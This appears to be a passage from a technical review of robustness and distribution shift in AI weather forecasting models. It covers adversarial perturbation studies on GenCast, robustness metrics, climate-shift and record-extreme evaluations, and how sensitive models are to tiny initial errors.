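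The strongest results on a newer model come from Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*. They tested GenCast, a Google ensemble model that they report outperforms the best traditional system at medium range. They randomly picked 100 of the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres and a random date in 2022 for each, then changed the initial condition two days before that date so that GenCast would wrongly forecast extreme weather there. They limited the perturbation to 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error, which is the typical difference between a short-range forecast and the later estimate of the same atmosphere. They considered a perturbation of that size smaller than the influence of one satellite.

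At this limit, the perturbations raised the forecast temperature by an average of 24.6 °C, the 12-hour rainfall by 221 mm, and the wind speed by 30.7 metres per second, about the wind speed of a Category 1 hurricane. Much smaller perturbations, about 0.08% for wind and temperature and less than 0.05% for rain, were enough to turn an ordinary forecast into an extreme one.

The same method could also hide real disasters. It moved the predicted landfall of Hurricane Katrina in 2005 away from New Orleans. It removed the heavy rain of Cyclone Amphan in 2020 from the forecast for the region the storm was about to hit, and the storm seemed to fade plausibly over the sea. In the forecast for a 2006 European heat wave, it lowered temperatures around the North Sea to an unnaturally mild 5 to 10 °C.

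Imgrund and colleagues compared their perturbations with those from two other attack methods, but not with random noise of the same size. Such noise would presumably have very little effect, because GenCast already forecasts well from inputs with much larger natural errors. Their one-degree grid had more than 5 million values per atmospheric state and was coarser than FourCastNetv2's quarter-degree grid. They also had full access to the model and altered the finished initial condition. A real attacker could alter only some of the observations that go into it, and would have to keep doing so as new forecasts came out.

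A large movement does not prove that a model is defective, because the atmosphere itself amplifies some small changes. Winkler and Denhard (2025), in *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction*, study this growth in Pangu-Weather, with the aim of starting better ensembles. They measure

‖δ_τ‖ / ‖δ₀‖,

where δ₀ is a small initial perturbation and δ_τ is the difference it has made to the forecast after a time τ. For very small perturbations, the largest value of this ratio over all directions is in effect a local Lipschitz constant, which applies near one particular state of the atmosphere.

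Winkler and Denhard found large-scale patterns that grew from the start of Pangu-Weather's forecast. They explain that random noise may not grow at all, and that where the air is not already unstable, the noise may take days to organize into patterns that affect large-scale weather. Pangu-Weather probably also removes some of the noise. Its inner layers hold far fewer numbers than the maps it processes, and the version they used advances one day at a time, which favours large, long-lived features.

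Part of the gap between random and worst-case results reflects how the atmosphere behaves. Pu and colleagues found the gap in a conventional weather model too, and a model without it would misrepresent the atmosphere. But a false rise of 24.6 °C within two days, caused by changes much smaller than ordinary errors in the data, looks more like an artefact of GenCast. Running a numerical model from the same perturbed states would test this.

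### Do worst-case measures misjudge the risk from natural errors?

A common way to score the robustness of a single prediction is to find the smallest perturbation that changes it. The assumption is that a prediction is safer when it takes a larger perturbation to change it. Scher and Trügler show that two predictions can have the same score but very different risks.

One of their examples is a rule with two conditions, which could be a road authority's warning of ice when the temperature is below one limit and the humidity is above another. On Monday both readings satisfy their conditions by exactly one standard deviation of the measurement error. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the chance that at least one of them cancels the warning is 1 − 0.84², or about 29%. On Tuesday the temperature is again one standard deviation inside its limit, but the humidity is so high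 that no realistic error in it matters. The chance falls to 16%, even though the nearest input that would change the answer is equally far away on both days.

The direction of the likely errors matters too. If the errors in two instruments tend to go up and down together, some nearby inputs are much more likely than others, and the nearest harmful input may be one that hardly ever occurs. Scher and Trügler therefore recommend modelling the errors for each input separately and computing the probability that the prediction changes:

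P = ∫ C(x, δ) p_x(δ) dδ,

where p_x is the probability density of the errors at input x, and C is 1 if the perturbation changes the prediction and 0 if it does not. (The version in their main text also has a denominator, apparently by mistake, because the worked solutions in their appendix omit it.) Their robustness score is 1 − P. *Quantifying probabilistic robustness of tree-based classifiers against natural distortions* (2022) adopts the measure but prefers the name "probabilistic robustness" to their "real-world-robustness".

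They tested it on a small neural network that uses ten weather variables from ERA5 to predict whether visibility at the airport in Graz, Austria, will fall below 10 km. ERA5 also includes ten alternative versions of each hour's weather, which show how uncertain the variables are and how their errors are correlated. For many hours, the prediction was practically certain to stay the same under these errors, and a change was never more likely than not. The distance to the nearest changed prediction would not have shown how likely a change was. The two scores also ranked predictions differently on two standard datasets, one of iris flowers and one of radar signals from the ionosphere.

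Scher and Trügler say that their method, which estimates P by drawing many random errors, is bound to fail when a model has a large number of inputs. This seems too pessimistic, because the estimate's accuracy depends on the number of draws and on P, not on the number of inputs. With 10,000 draws and a P of 1%, the standard error is about 0.1 percentage points, whether the model has ten inputs or 75 million. *Huge ensembles* showed that AI weather models are fast enough to make thousands of forecasts a day. It is much harder to describe the joint distribution of 75 million errors realistically. Rare failures are also a problem, since a one-in-a-million change would need millions of draws to show up reliably.

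A low P under natural errors provides no protection against an attacker, who has no reason to choose a likely perturbation. Imgrund and colleagues point out that weather centres check incoming data with rules designed to catch natural faults, such as a value that doesn't fit its neighbours or recent forecasts, and not small coordinated changes. In their calculations, even a statistical test that used perfect knowledge of the normal noise would have detected only about 3% of the perturbations needed to produce false wind or temperature extremes, and 0.2% of those for rain. They regard such an attack as beyond ordinary criminals but possible for a state. Where nobody has both a motive and access to the data, their results are little guide to how likely a bad forecast is.

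Natural errors can still come closer to the worst case than independent noise does, a possibility Zhang and colleagues raise. For example, if the errors in a million readings have a pairwise correlation of just 0.01, they typically move the average of those readings by about √0.01, or a tenth, of the worst case. Independent errors of the same size typically move it by about a thousandth of the worst case. A test with independent noise can therefore understate the risk from ordinary faults by a factor of a hundred.

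The worst-case test is more useful when a model passes it than when it fails. If no perturbation up to size e moves the forecast by more than t, then no natural error up to that size does either. If some perturbation does move it further, the model may still be stable under natural errors, but only an average-case test with realistic errors can show whether it is.

### What certified bounds can guarantee

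A search for harmful perturbations can show that a model is unstable but never that it is stable, because it may miss a worse perturbation. A certified bound is mathematically proven to hold for every perturbation in a stated set. Tocchetti and colleagues define certified robustness as a guarantee of stable classification for any input within a certain range. In practice, as Scher and Trügler describe, researchers may draw a box around one input and prove that the classifier gives the same answer throughout it. For a forecast, the corresponding proof would show that the output moves by no more than t. A search gives a lower bound on the worst-case movement, and a certificate gives an upper bound.

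The guarantee holds only for the perturbations the proof covers. If the proof covers only small changes in value, the guarantee does not apply to larger changes or to a missing variable. It also does not show that the original forecast was correct. Scher and Trügler noted in 2022 that such proofs required strong restrictions on the perturbations.

Rollouts add another difficulty, because a bound from multiplied Lipschitz constants can be valid but too loose to help a forecaster. Imgrund and colleagues wrote in 2025 that certifiably robust models were not yet available for weather forecasting, and they advised against large-scale use of AI weather models unless the data sources can be fully trusted. Scher and Trügler propose a less demanding proof, which would put an upper limit on the probability that natural errors change the prediction. It would not cover deliberate attacks, but it might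 be possible for models that can never satisfy a guarantee about every perturbation.

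## How is accuracy under changed conditions defined and measured?

A perturbation test keeps the outcome fixed, but when conditions change, outcomes change too. For example, a model trained on weather from 1979 to 2017 will have to forecast the summers of the 2030s. No undisturbed version of those summers exists for comparison, so a tester can only check how closely the forecasts match what happens. Under distribution shift, the distribution of a model's training data, P, differs from the distribution of the data it receives in use, Q.

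### What can change between training and use

The joint distribution of inputs X and outcomes Y factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X) = P(Y) P(X | Y),

where P(Y | X) is the distribution of outcomes for a given input. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) does not. In a harsh winter the council's thermometer may show −10 °C at 6 p.m. far more often than it used to. If the air still loses six degrees overnight, the rule x − 6 remains correct. A neural network that had only ever met mild evenings might fail, because nothing in its training determined what it should do at −10 °C.

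Under label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) does not. This assumption fits medical diagnosis better than weather forecasting. Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients have flu, and fever occurs in 80% of patients with flu and 20% of the others. A patient with a fever then has flu with probability 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 31%. If an epidemic raises the share of patients with flu to half, and the fever rates in each group stay the same, the probability rises to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10), or 80%. A model that learned the first figure would still predict 31%, which is far too low.

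Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X), the relation between input and outcome. If new buildings keep the town warmer at night, so that the air cools by only four degrees, the rule x − 6 predicts a low that is two degrees too cold every night. A thermometer that starts to read two degrees too high and stays that way all winter also changes this relation, because a reading of 7 °C now precedes a low of −1 °C instead of +1 °C. The same fault on a single evening would be a perturbation.

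Under pure covariate shift, a tester can sometimes estimate performance on Q from old data, by giving more weight to the old cases that resemble the new ones:

E over Q of L(f(x), y) = E over P of [q(x)/p(x)] L(f(x), y),

where p and q are the probability densities of the inputs. The method requires p(x) to be above zero wherever q(x) is. It therefore breaks down for weather that the old record does not contain, since there are no old cases to weight. It also fails under concept shift, where even a perfect match among the inputs comes with the wrong outcomes.

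### A small drop or a high score

The most direct measure is the risk on the new distribution, which is the average loss there:

R_Q(f) = E[L(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from Q.

The drop is the risk on the new distribution minus the risk on the old one, R_Q(f) − R_P(f). For a model that will be used under several kinds of conditions, the worst-distribution risk is the largest R_Q(f) over a stated set of distributions, such as one for each region or season. In classification, researchers usually report accuracy instead of risk, so the drop is the old accuracy minus the new.

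Which of two models is better can depend on which of these measures is used. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example, and the first three rows of the table contain its figures.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the standard test | 80% | 90% |
| Accuracy after the shift | 75% | 76% |
| Drop | 5 points | 14 points |
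| Share of accuracy kept | 94% | 84% |
| Effective robustness, with an assumed baseline | +6 points | −7 points |

Taori and colleagues would call model A the more robust. But B is the better choice for use after the shift, because it makes 24 mistakes in a hundred where A makes 25. The drop in accuracy measures how badly the standard test would mislead someone who saw no other results.

Effective robustness is their attempt to separate robustness from general skill. They evaluated 204 image classifiers in 213 test conditions, and found that a network's score on the standard test predicts its score on shifted photographs very well. For ImageNetV2, a second set of test photographs that researchers gathered by repeating the original procedure, the fit was almost perfect (r² = 1.00). They therefore subtract the accuracy that the old score would lead one to expect:

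ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − b(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is accuracy after the shift, and b is the baseline fitted to ordinary models. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) spells out the fit, which is a straight line after each accuracy a has been converted to ln a − ln(1 − a). Comparing models A and B requires a definite line, so take one that lowers every converted score by 0.6. An ordinary model at 80% would then fall to 69%, and one at 90% would fall to 83%.

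 The last row of the table rests on this assumed line, which is for illustration and does not come from Taori and colleagues.

Most training methods meant to make networks robust gave no effective robustness on natural shifts, and performance on artificially damaged images was at best a weak guide to performance on new photographs. This is a reason not to treat a noise test like the one on Florence as evidence of a forecasting model's accuracy in a changed climate. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception, but it did not always help. One network trained on 300 million images gained 7.4 points of effective robustness on a set of video frames, while another trained on the same images scored slightly below the baseline in a different test. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) notes that enlarging a training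 set without changing its distribution does not raise effective robustness, so variety seems to matter more than size.

A model can have high effective robustness and still be a poor choice. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a training method brings about:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f),

where f′ is the network with the method and f the same network without it. On one set of video frames, adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) guards against the same problem with a pass rule. A model must keep at least 90% of its original accuracy, and models with an original accuracy below 75% cannot qualify. Model A passes and model B fails, even though B is more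 accurate after the shift.

Effective robustness also depends on the baseline fitting well. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) recommends checking the fit with R², because the straight-line pattern may not hold for every shift. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested methods that predict a model's accuracy on shifted data and found that they failed where the data contained strong spurious correlations, which are links between a cue and the right answer that hold in some data but not in others.

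*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compares two ways of training a text classifier on data in which an actor cue tends to go with one label, and it is a good example of what an average can hide. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, while invariant risk minimization discourages the model from relying on cues whose relationship to the label varies between sets of training data.

| Test condition | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimization |
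|---|---|---|
| No cue | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Cue agrees with the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Cue contradicts the label | 57.4% | 67.1% |
| Simple average | 73.4% | 70.4% |

Ordinary training scores three points higher on average but almost ten points lower in the worst condition. The choice between the two methods depends on how likely the third condition is and how serious its errors would be. The worst-distribution score also depends on which conditions the evaluators think to include, since a condition they leave out cannot lower it.

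### Forecasts from a colder and a warmer climate

Climate change is the most obvious shift for weather models. *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate* (Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues, 2024) tested ECMWF's AIFS, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather without retraining them. Each model made a ten-day forecast from every day of three years. The year 1955, about 1.4 °C colder than 2023, stood in for the pre-industrial climate, and 2023 represented the present. The future was represented by the year 2049 from a detailed physical simulation, about 1.5 °C warmer than 2023.

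All three models kept their skill, as measured by the root mean square error (RMSE) of temperature near the ground. RMSE is the square root of the average squared error. It grew over the ten days much the same way in forecasts started from 2049 conditions as in those started from 2023. Forecasts started from 1955 were somewhat worse but still skilful.

The forecasts also drifted towards the climate of the training data. In forecasts started from 2049 conditions, the global average temperature fell by 0.04 °C a day in AIFS and 0.07 °C a day in Pangu-Weather. In those started from 1955 conditions, it rose by 0.3 °C over ten days in both AIFS and GraphCast. Pangu-Weather also cools by about 0.03 °C a day in the present climate, so the warmer climate accounts for roughly 0.04 °C a day of its cooling, about the same as for AIFS. GraphCast's global average stayed steady in the 2049 forecasts only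 because cooling over land offset warming over the tropical oceans.

A drift like this can have little effect on the RMSE, because a bias adds only its square to the mean squared error, as the faulty thermometer's offset did. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2.5 °C, a bias of 0.4 °C raises the RMSE only to about 2.53 °C. But 0.4 °C is more than a quarter of the difference between 2023 and 2049, and AIFS lost that much in ten days. Although the bias matters little to someone planning for tomorrow, it would matter a great deal in a long climate simulation, where each step starts from the previous one.

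Part of the drift comes from concept shift. All three models' forecasts cooled strongly over the Weddell Sea, off Antarctica. The simulated sea has lost much of its ice by 2049, and the models receive no information about ice. The same air warms over open water in a way it would not over ice, so the old relation between today's air and tomorrow's no longer holds there.

The result for 2049 is weaker evidence than that for 1955, because the "truth" for 2049 is the output of a physical model. AIFS and GraphCast had extra training on data from that model's family, and Rackow and colleagues suspect that this helped AIFS make smaller errors in the first two days of forecasts started from 2049 conditions than in those started from 2023 conditions. A rise of 1.5 °C is also small compared with ordinary day-to-day differences. Most days in 2049 probably resemble some day in the training record, and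 the test provides less evidence about the days that don't.

### Storms and heat that the training data lack

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested a model on cyclones stronger than those in its training data. They retrained the first FourCastNet after deleting every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa. This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5. As a control, they trained other copies after removing a random quarter of the data but keeping the strong storms. They then tested all the copies on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, running each forecast from 51 slightly different initial conditions.

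The copies trained without strong cyclones could not forecast one. Their predicted storms barely deepened below 980 hPa, while the real ones fell below 970 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in their training data, these copies predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all the forecasts from the full-data and control copies reached Category 5 pressure, but none from the copies trained without strong cyclones did. The control copies also had less training data but did about as well as the full-data copies, so the smaller amount of data did not cause the failure.

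The deprived copies were about as good as the others at forecasting ordinary global weather, weaker cyclones and storm tracks. Their score on the old distribution therefore did not reveal the failure, and neither did their forecasts, which showed a plausible moderate hurricane.

The reduced training set still contained many pressures below 988 hPa, in storms outside the tropics. These did not help, presumably because pressure and wind are less closely linked in such storms, which have a different structure. Strong cyclones from another ocean were more useful. Copies trained without the strong storms of just one ocean, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic, still forecast that the test storms there would intensify, and in 3 of 13 western Pacific cases they matched the copies trained on the full data. Whether a storm is "outside the training data" therefore depends more on whether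 the model has learned from similar storms anywhere than on whether one value is more extreme than any it was trained on. Sun and colleagues expect other AI models to behave the same way, but they retrained only this one.

The 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave was a real event outside the training range. *On the robustness of AI model forecast skill and initial condition uncertainty* (Miyawaki, Fei and colleagues, 2025), a conference abstract, reports that eight AI models forecast it about as well as ECMWF's physical model, and that their forecasts were accurate less than seven days ahead.

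A correct forecast of one unprecedented event can be partly luck. According to the same abstract, earlier researchers had found particular initial conditions from which one model forecast the heatwave 10 or 12 days ahead. When Miyawaki and colleagues gave these conditions to all eight AI models, the accuracy varied widely. In ensembles of 1,000 forecasts from NeuralGCM, one of the eight, more than one set of initial conditions led to an accurate long-range forecast. They suggest that an error in the initial conditions may have cancelled an error in the model.

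### Do physical models forecast records better?

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, used a very large sample instead of single events. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who tested FourCastNet with chosen perturbations.) For every grid cell on land outside Antarctica and every calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They collected every case in 2020 that broke one of these records: 162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. One heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells, so the number of independent events is much smaller.

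Zhang and colleagues compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physical forecast. Over all weather, most of the AI models had a lower RMSE than HRES. On record-breaking events, HRES beat all of them at almost every lead time, and the pattern was the same in 2018. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme values in their training data. In a talk on this work, they also cite two studies in which AI models did worse than HRES on the 2021 heatwave, contrary to Miyawaki and colleagues.

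Selecting cases by their outcome leads to the forecaster's dilemma. Someone who predicts a record every day will look excellent on record days because the score leaves out false alarms. Zhang and colleagues therefore also counted false alarms and repeated the comparison on cases that a forecast, rather than an observation, had marked as records, and HRES still did better.

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) dispute the comparison. An AI model that minimizes squared error learns to forecast the mean of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow has an 80% chance of 30 °C and a 20% chance of a record 40 °C, its best forecast is 32 °C, so it will never predict the record. HRES sometimes predicts it because it computes a single possible course of the weather. The researchers also found HRES much more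 accurate on records than the mean of ECMWF's own ensemble. Since both come from the same physical system, such a gap can appear without any difference in the physics.

Averaging may not explain the whole gap. It should soften a forecast least at short lead times, when the outcome is least uncertain, but Zhang and colleagues found the largest gap at those lead times.

Wessel and colleagues compared ensemble forecasts of record heat over land in 2022 from two Google models, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, and from ECMWF's physical ensemble. They scored each ensemble's probability of a record with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the record was broken, 0 if not). Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score was 24% better than the physical ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% better. Between 39% and 45% of the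 records were hotter than every member of the physical ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. A standard statistical correction reduced the physical ensemble's figure to 9–16%, so many of its misses came from faults that are easy to correct, but its Brier scores were still worse than the Google models'.

GenCast's advantage on records was smaller in some regions than globally, falling to 1–2% in Australia and the southern mid-latitudes. Judged by its worst region, GenCast showed almost no gain over the physical ensemble.

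The results also depend on which dataset is treated as the truth. For 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 record cases and ECMWF's operational analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The AI ensembles scored clearly better than the physical ensemble against the operational analysis. The results against ERA5 were mixed, and the physical ensemble had the better Brier score for records at a lead time of three days. The AI models scored better again at 5,778 weather stations, by 7–10% at three days, but about half of the station records were hotter than the forecasts from every member of either AI ensemble.

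Wessel and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI models can extrapolate. They define records relative to 1979–2017, but the two models were further trained on operational data that presumably includes later years, so some of the heat may not have exceeded what was in their training data. The study also covers only one year and one variable.

Results for hurricanes are less favourable. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* In about 90% of 41 storms from the 2025 season, the model behind WeatherNext 2 gave a higher probability to the storm's true position than the physical ensemble did. But both it and GenCast tended to underestimate the strongest winds early in the forecast, while the physical ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. Using an ensemble did not fix the problem Lizerbram and colleagues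 had found with Florence, where the predicted track was good but the predicted storm was too weak.

### Posterior agreement

All of these measures score forecasts against outcomes. Carvalho, Jiménez Rodríguez and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* (2025) that such scores measure generalization, or how well a model does its task, rather than robustness. They want a score that never rises as the shift grows and that separates models only by how they respond to the shift. Like Tibo and colleagues, they count a constant classifier as robust by definition, whereas accuracy would rank it below a perfect classifier.

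Their alternative, posterior agreement, needs a test set X′ and a shifted version X″ of the same N cases. For each case i, the classifier gives a score Fₖ to each of K classes. The method turns the scores into probabilities,

pᵢ(k) = exp(sFₖ(xᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(sFⱼ(xᵢ)),

where s controls how sharply they favour the top class. At s = 0 all classes are equally likely, and at a very large s the top class gets almost all the probability. The measure then finds the s that makes the two sets of probabilities overlap most:

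PA = max over s ≥ 0 of { ln K + (1/N) Σᵢ ln Σₖ pᵢ′(k) pᵢ″(k) }.

It runs from 0 to ln K, and no outcome y appears in it.

Suppose a classifier predicts frost or no frost for ten evenings, always with equal confidence, and the shift changes one answer. A large s raises the score for the nine agreements but lowers it very sharply for the one disagreement, because the logarithm of a tiny overlap is a large negative number. The best value of s gives a PA of 0.37, out of a maximum of ln 2 (0.69). If five answers change, the PA is 0.

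When confidence varies, PA captures a difference that accuracy misses, because a changed answer counts less against a classifier that was unsure of it. In tests with adversarial images, an undefended network stayed confident in answers that the attack had changed. It ranked low on PA, but the share of failed attacks overstated its robustness, especially when the attack had altered only a few images. On ImageNet, however, the two measures ranked the defended networks in the same order.

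The constant classifier is a serious objection to PA for anyone who relies on the forecasts. A program that always answers "no frost" gets the maximum PA of 0.69, yet a council relying on it would never salt the roads. This may not matter to a researcher comparing defences, but the council's losses depend on whether the road freezes. Taori and colleagues also object that raw accuracy mixes skill with robustness, but their measure subtracts a baseline and still checks every answer against the truth.

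PA also covers only covariate shift. If the town starts to lose four degrees overnight instead of six, a classifier that keeps its old answers will be wrong more often, but PA cannot detect this. It requires two versions of each case as well, so it could not have scored most of the weather tests described here. A record heatwave has no ordinary version, and no day in 2049 corresponds to a particular day in 2023. PA is better suited to a hospital that has replaced a scanner and can image the same patients on both machines. Staff could see from a low PA within days that the program's answers had changed, long before the diagnoses were confirmed.

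## Can a forecast be stable and still wrong?

A forecast can be stable and still wrong, and it can also be accurate but unstable. A predictor that always returns 2 °C is perfectly stable, so it would pass a stability test even though it is almost always wrong. If a quantity doubles every hour, the rule f(x) = 256x gives its value eight hours from now. The forecast is exactly right when the reading x is exact, but an error of one unit in the reading changes it by 256 units.

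### What a stable forecast does guarantee

Suppose that a fault δ in the input moves the forecast by at most K|δ|, where K is the Lipschitz constant. Then for any outcome y,

|f(x + δ) − y| ≤ |f(x) − y| + K|δ|.

The left side is the error with the faulty input, and |f(x) − y| is the error with a sound one. The inequality holds because the forecast can't be further from the outcome than its original distance plus the distance it moved. For the council's rule, K is 1, so a thermometer that reads two degrees too high adds at most two degrees to the error.

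A small K therefore limits how much input errors can worsen a forecast, but it doesn't make the forecast accurate. It also limits how much better inputs can help, since replacing a faulty thermometer with a sound one can reduce the error by at most K|δ|. The constant predictor has a K of 0, so a council that relies on it would not get better forecasts by buying better instruments.

The guarantee covers the absolute error, but the squared error can grow by much more if the forecast was already poor. Raising the error from 0 to 2 degrees adds 4 to the squared error, while raising it from 3 to 5 adds 16.

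### Damping a noisy reading

Up to a point, making a forecast less sensitive can make it more accurate. Let the true value y vary around an average of zero with a variance of 1, and let the instrument add independent noise n with a variance of 0.25, so that the reading is x = y + n. The forecaster multiplies the reading by some number a. The error is ax − y = an − (1 − a)y, and the mean squared error is

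MSE = (1 − a)² + 0.25a².

The mean squared error is smallest when *a* = 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. If *y* and *n* both follow bell curves, no other rule of any kind has a lower error. The multiplier *a* also measures stability, since a one-unit fault in the input moves the forecast by *a* units.

| Multiplier a | Mean squared error | Average forecast when the true value is 3 | Share of forecasts above 2 (true share 2.3%) |
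|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (trust the reading) | 0.25 | 3.0 | 3.7% |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 2.4 | 1.3% |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 1.8 | 0.1% |
| 0 (always the average) | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |

Multipliers of 1 and 0.6 give equally accurate forecasts, although a fault moves the forecast much further when the multiplier is 1. A multiplier below 0.6 gives less accurate forecasts than using the raw reading.

The rule that works best on average is not the best for extreme values. For a given true value y, the multiplier 0.8 has a mean squared error of 0.04y² + 0.16, which exceeds the raw reading's 0.25 once y is more than 1.5 from the average. If true values follow a bell curve, this happens about 13% of the time. At a true value of 3, the damped forecast's mean squared error is 0.52, more than twice the raw reading's. This kind of damping may be one reason FourCastNetv2 made Florence too weak even without added noise.

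The right amount of damping also depends on how accurate the thermometer is. With an exact thermometer, the best multiplier is 1, and a rule tuned to the old thermometer would underestimate every departure from the average by a fifth.

### When a correct model has to be sensitive

In a system that doubles any difference at each step, two states that start 0.001 apart will be 0.002 apart after one step, 0.004 after two, and 0.256 after eight. A faithful model of this system must amplify small differences in its input by the same amount in its forecast.

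A model that is more stable than the system has to be wrong somewhere. Let x and x′ be the two starting states, and y and y′ their outcomes. Then

|f(x) − y| + |f(x′) − y′| ≥ |y − y′| − |f(x) − f(x′)|.

If the forecasts differ by only 0.001 while the outcomes differ by 0.256, the two forecast errors add up to at least 0.255. At least one forecast is therefore off by 0.1275 or more, even though the inputs were perfect.

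The faithful model's forecasts also go wrong when its inputs are imperfect. An input error of 0.001 grows to a forecast error of 0.256 after eight steps. Once the error has grown large enough, a single damped forecast, which stays closer to the average, will have a lower mean squared error than the faithful model's. An ensemble from a sensitive model gives both the damped forecast, as its average, and the extremes, in its individual runs.

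In the doubling system, halving the initial error buys one more step of useful forecast, and halving it again buys another. With good enough instruments, one could forecast as far ahead as one liked. Most weather scientists think that the atmosphere doesn't allow this, because its smallest errors grow fastest. Suppose an error's last doubling takes a day, the doubling before that half a day, and the one before that a quarter of a day. All the doublings together then take less than two days, however small the error was at the start. (The real figures are different, but the sum behaves in the same way.)

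In the strict sense, the butterfly effect is the spread of tiny errors from small scales to large ones. In simulations, these errors grow extremely fast inside storm clouds and change the whole cloud pattern within 6 to 12 hours. They then spread outwards, and after about two weeks even the largest weather patterns are unpredictable.

### Tiny errors grow too slowly in AI weather models

Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, compared Pangu-Weather with ICON, a numerical weather model from Germany. They chose a start on 26 June 2021, when storms were building over North America. From ECMWF they took five perturbations that represent the present uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere. They ran both models with these perturbations at full size and again at a thousandth of that size. To measure how far the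 forecasts had spread apart, they used the difference kinetic energy,

DKE = var(u) + var(v),

where u and v are the two components of the horizontal wind high in the atmosphere, and the variance is across the five forecasts.

With the tiny perturbations, the DKE in Pangu-Weather grew by a factor of only 3.1 in three days and ended up about 100,000 times smaller than in ICON. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of wind speed, so the differences in wind were roughly 300 times too small. Pangu-Weather's errors also grew in the same places whatever their size, whereas in ICON tiny errors grew in quite different places from large ones.

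Yet the models were about equally accurate. Three days ahead, the typical error in the west–east wind was between 4.6 and 4.9 metres per second in every experiment, and Pangu-Weather was marginally the best. Selz and Craig made this comparison only to check their set-up, and it covers a single date, but it is a very clear example of two models with similar accuracy and very different sensitivity.

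Selz and Craig originally thought it very unlikely that other AI models would behave differently, but when they repeated the experiment with six AI models in a 2026 follow-up, some did. They also varied the size of the initial perturbations to test whether each model implies a limit to how far ahead anyone could forecast.

| Model | Fast growth of tiny errors? | Implied limit of prediction |
|---|---|---|
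| ICON | Yes, mainly where it rains | 12–13 days |
| Pangu-Weather, Aurora | No | None |
| FourCastNetv2, NeuralGCM on an ordinary processor (CPU) | No | None |
| FourCastNetv2 on a graphics processor (GPU) | Weak | Unclear |
| GenCast on a GPU | Weak | Unclear |
| NeuralGCM on a GPU | Yes | About 17 days |
| GraphCast | Yes, and faster on a GPU | About 15 days on a GPU, 17 on a CPU |

GraphCast, GenCast, NeuralGCM and FourCastNetv2 therefore seem to come closer to the physical model, but this is because of rounding errors. AI models normally run on GPUs, where they calculate with fewer digits, and the resulting errors can be larger than the tiny perturbations and act as random noise. This noise covered the map fairly evenly instead of appearing where it was raining. For FourCastNetv2 and NeuralGCM, it vanished when Selz and Craig ran the same model on a CPU. On a GPU, even a model that is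 deterministic in principle can produce slightly different forecasts from identical starts.

The six models differ greatly in size and design, so Selz and Craig suspect the training data. Every model learned from estimates of the atmosphere that contain today's full uncertainty. The errors in those estimates are a thousand times larger than the perturbations in the experiment, so a model cannot learn from the data what a tiny difference leads to. Most of the models also minimize squared or absolute error, which, as with record heat, favours something like the average outcome. Two almost identical inputs fit almost the same outcomes, so their forecasts should be almost identical. By this argument, a perfectly trained deterministic model would be insensitive to tiny errors, as the multiplier of 0.8 is.

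The comparison depends on treating ICON as the truth. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) objects that disagreeing with a numerical model does not by itself make an AI model wrong. It also reports that small errors do grow fast in the version of Pangu-Weather that advances one hour at a time instead of a day. They grow at a rate that depends on their size and spread from small scales to large ones, much as in ICON. The paper stops short of calling this the real butterfly effect. The one-hour version's forecasts are also less accurate than the one-day version's, so sensitivity to small errors does not prove that a model is accurate either.

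GenCast is harder to classify because researchers have tested different things under the name "butterfly effect". *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) cites an evaluation by Kim and colleagues, which suggests that GenCast's errors grow too slowly at very large and very small scales. Selz and Craig reply that this evaluation concerned errors of the size found in daily forecasting, not the butterfly effect as they define it.

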